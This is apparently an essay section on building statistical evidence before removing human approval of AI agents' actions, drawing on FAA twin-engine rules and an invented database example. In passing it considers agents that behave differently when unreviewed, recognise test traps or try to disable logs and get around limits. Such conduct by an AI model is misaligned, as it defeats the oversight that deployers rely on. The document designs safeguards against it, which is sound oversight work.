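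An engine's reliability doesn't depend much on how far away the nearest airport is, so a record from short routes is useful for long ones. An agent's record may transfer less well, because the agent could behave differently when nobody reviews its work. Some aircraft equipment also faces new conditions on long routes, and the FAA requires direct evidence about it. For example, if the aircraft relies on starting its auxiliary power unit in flight, the manufacturer has to show that the unit will start after hours in the cold at high altitude. Fire suppression in the cargo hold has to last for the longest diversion plus 15 minutes.

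More testing can replace some of the service record. With the Boeing 777, the FAA introduced a route to approval that requires no service hours. The manufacturer must test the complete propulsion system, fly diversions of the maximum length, and show that it has corrected relevant problems from earlier aircraft. A combined route requires most of this testing, plus 15,000 engine-hours in service.

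The FAA keeps monitoring engine shutdown rates after it grants approval and can withdraw that approval. Extended twin-engine flights grew from under 1,000 a month in 1985 to over 1,000 a day in 2004, while shutdown rates fell to less than half their 1980s level. Better engines might have lowered the rates without the rule, but the wider permission evidently didn't stop the improvement.

### Unsupervised changes to a production database

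The same approach can work for an AI agent. Suppose an agent makes 3,000 changes a month to a company's live customer database, and a person approves each one. Each review takes five minutes and costs $5. The company wants to drop the approval step. All numbers in this example are invented.

It starts by defining the hazard class as updates and deletions that affect at most 100 customer rows. The class excludes payment records, changes to the database's structure, and rows that trigger emails or other outside actions, because restoring the data wouldn't undo their effects. The database enforces these limits, so neither the agent nor a confident employee decides what is eligible. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) argues that such controls should hold even if an attacker has taken over the agent completely.

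The tolerable incident rate depends on how much damage an incident does. Without limits or backups, a wrong change might cost $50,000. If the company accepts an average loss of $5 per change, the same as the cost of review, it can tolerate one incident in 10,000 changes. By the rule of three, it would need about 30,000 unsupervised changes without an incident to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that. This would take ten months, but the agent's provider replaces the model every three months, so no single model would be in use long enough.

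Limiting the damage reduces the evidence needed. Suppose the company saves a copy of the affected rows before each change, and restoring them after a mistake costs $1,000 in staff time. If restoration fails in 1 percent of cases, at an extra cost of $50,000, the average incident costs $1,500. The company can then tolerate one incident in 300 changes, but it has to show that restoration works and that staff notice incidents. It wants 95 percent confidence in the whole argument, so it divides the 5 percent doubt equally among three claims:

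| Claim | Evidence | Results needed, with no failures | Does a new model reset it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 incident in 300 unsupervised changes | Live unsupervised changes | 1,291 | Yes |
| Restoration fails at most 1 time in 100 | Restore drills on copies | 408 | No, unless the database or backups change |
| Auditors notice at least 95% of incidents | Wrong changes planted in dummy customer records | 80 | Partly, since its mistakes may be harder to spot |

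The drills and planted errors each require ln(0.05/3) ÷ ln(1 − p) trials, where p is the highest tolerable failure rate. The figure for live changes also allows for the 5 percent of incidents that auditors might miss. In total, 1,779 observations replace 30,000 live changes, and 488 of those observations put no customer data at risk. The drills must imitate mistakes the agent might make, including ones that staff discover days later, when other changes may depend on the wrong data.

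Before the agent makes any unsupervised change, the company tests the agent itself with planted traps. One request might concern two customers with the same name, and another might match 40,000 rows instead of 40. If the agent handles 59 different traps correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate on such traps is 5 percent. If 1 in 20 real changes contains a trap, that implies at most one incident in 400 changes. It would take about 1,180 ordinary changes to get the same evidence. But the traps may be easier than real ones, or the agent may recognise them as tests. The company should therefore require a pass before it allows unsupervised changes, like the prior evidence that Bishop and colleagues ask for, and still observe live changes afterwards.

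Next, the company randomly assigns eligible changes to run unsupervised or with approval, so that staff can't give the agent only easy changes to make alone. During the trial, the agent should get the same signals about whether anyone is reviewing its work as it would get afterward. Otherwise the company can't learn from the trial whether the agent behaves differently when nobody checks.

Auditors who don't know the assignment then grade each change as the agent first proposed it, before any reviewer or limit could stop it. This provides far more information than counting incidents. Suppose the agent proposes a hazardous change 0.5 percent of the time, and the database limits block nine in ten of these, which leaves an incident rate of 1 in 2,000. The company wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a tripling of the hazard rate when nobody reviews the changes:

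| What the company counts | Rates to tell apart | Changes needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous proposals | 0.5% and 1.5% | about 1,550 |
| Incidents | 0.05% and 0.15% | about 15,700 |

With the larger count, the trial takes about a month and also provides the 1,291 live changes. The unsupervised group would average about 0.8 incidents, costing about $1,200. If related changes come in batches, the company should randomise whole batches. With a design effect of 2, it would need twice as many changes.

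The company writes its stopping rule before the trial begins:

- It ends the trial if a restoration fails, or if the agent tries to disable the logs or get around the limits.
- After any other incident, all changes go back to approval while staff investigate.
- It pauses the trial if the agent makes eight or more hazardous proposals in its first 500 unsupervised changes. At the usual 0.5 percent, this would happen by chance only 0.4 percent of the time. If the rate has tripled, it would happen about 47 percent of the time.

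The company can't just restart the count after each incident. An agent with an incident rate of 1 in 300 has only a 1.7 percent chance of passing one trial, but about a 15 percent chance of passing at least one of ten. Many good agents would also fail, since one with an incident rate of 1 in 2,000 has only a 54 percent chance of passing. If the company decides in advance to allow one incident, it needs about 1,910 unsupervised changes, and the good agent's chance of passing rises to about 77 percent.

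After a successful trial, Bishop and colleagues' method can help limit the size of the next step based on the risk of a $50,000 loss. Suppose the company is 80 percent confident that such losses happen at most once in 200,000 changes. If none occurred in the 1,550 unsupervised changes, the worst-case chance of one in the next 4,650 is about 12 percent. The expected loss is then about $1.30 per change, which leaves about $3.70 of the $5 limit for the cheaper incidents.

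A new model goes back to the approval stage. The company replays old requests on copies, repeats the 59 traps with new variations, and runs the monthly trial again. If a new model came out every three months, the company would get about two months of full use from each version. The company keeps its evidence about restoration, which it would have lost if it had recorded only a single count of incident-free changes.

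### How deployers decide now

Some deployers have set permission levels but don't yet have the evidence to move between them. PegasusAI Studio is a web platform where scientists use AI agents to build and run large computations on shared computers. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the platform's developers, describes three levels. In "assist", the agent only answers and proposes. In "approve", riskier actions need a person's consent. In "autopilot", the agent acts without asking. The default is "approve". Agents can read logs and edit files inside the user's project without asking, but they need approval to write elsewhere and each time they submit a computation. Submitting a computation needs approval even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

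Thareja and colleagues haven't moved any class of actions to autopilot because they lack evidence that agents can carry them out reliably without human correction. To collect that evidence, the platform records whether the user asked the assistant for help after a failed run, whether a new run succeeded, and whether the user thought the suggestion fixed the problem. When they wrote the paper, they had no feedback to evaluate, and most users were developers or collaborators who already knew the underlying software.

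These records should show which repairs work, but they cover only runs that fail. A computation that finishes with wrong results or overwrites somebody's data would not appear in them. Before letting agents resubmit computations on their own, the developers would also need to audit a sample of runs that appeared to succeed.

Other schemes set permissions by type of action. Podala Narasimha's proposal for agents that manage servers, from October 2026, depends on the action and the environment:

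| Action | Development | Staging (final tests) | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews the proposal |
| Make a change | Automatic | Automatic, with notice | Needs approval |
| Delete | Needs approval | Needs approval | Forbidden |

Each agent also has a budget for changes, and a circuit breaker hands the problem to a person after repeated failed repairs. The scheme is a sensible way to limit damage, but Podala Narasimha reports no measurements and gives no rule for moving an action from "needs approval" to "automatic".

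Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026), in *AI-GRACE*, come closer to such a rule. Their framework has five levels of independence and requires a new decision for every expansion. Changes to the model, tools or authority trigger a targeted reassessment. They treat an absence of incidents as meaningful only if the operator could have detected failures, and they want logs to record attempted and completed actions separately. They let each organisation set the numbers, and they illustrate the method with a fictional bank.

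Capability alone doesn't determine what level of autonomy an agent should have. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision and defines its levels by whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It also proposes certificates in which an outside body would describe how autonomously an agent behaves. A buyer could use these certificates to compare products, but would still need evidence from its own hazard classes before letting an agent act without approval.

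Few deployers publish numerical thresholds like those of ETOPS for widening permissions. Taneja and Weber do publish minimum numbers of clean approvals, but these count approved actions rather than unsupervised ones. Anthropic published evidence when it made auto mode the default, but did not state beforehand what result would have stopped the change.

### The case against waiting

Requiring more evidence means paying for review for longer. In the database example, full review costs $15,000 a month. If the true incident rate is 1 in 2,000, the agent would cause about $2,250 of damage a month without review, so each extra month of review wastes at least $12,750.

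The waste is greater if reviewers have stopped paying attention. Podala Narasimha lists delay and approval fatigue among the drawbacks of human review, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. If the company's reviewers did no better, they would prevent only about $300 of damage a month.

But the company can't know this in advance. If the incident rate without review were 1 in 100, the damage would be $45,000 a month, three times the cost of review. Given this uncertainty, a short trial that limits the possible damage makes more sense than removing review everywhere or keeping it indefinitely.

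Some evidence also comes only from use. Bishop and colleagues call incremental deployment "the only sure way" to build up evidence of sufficient safety. Waymo's cars had a long record on city streets, but their problems with freeway construction zones came to light when they began carrying passengers on freeways. Koopman could object that this makes the public part of the experiment. That objection is weaker for a database change that the company can reverse than for a driverless car, but it is just as strong for an agent whose mistakes would expose medical records.

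Operators and manufacturers made a similar argument when the FAA extended some ETOPS requirements to passenger aircraft with three or four engines. They said that 35 years of safe flying showed the rules were unnecessary and too expensive. The FAA replied that more flights now used polar routes and fewer airports were available for diversions. But it dropped the extra maintenance programme for these aircraft because they had more engines and the engines were reliable, and it exempted most cargo flights because it couldn't justify the cost.
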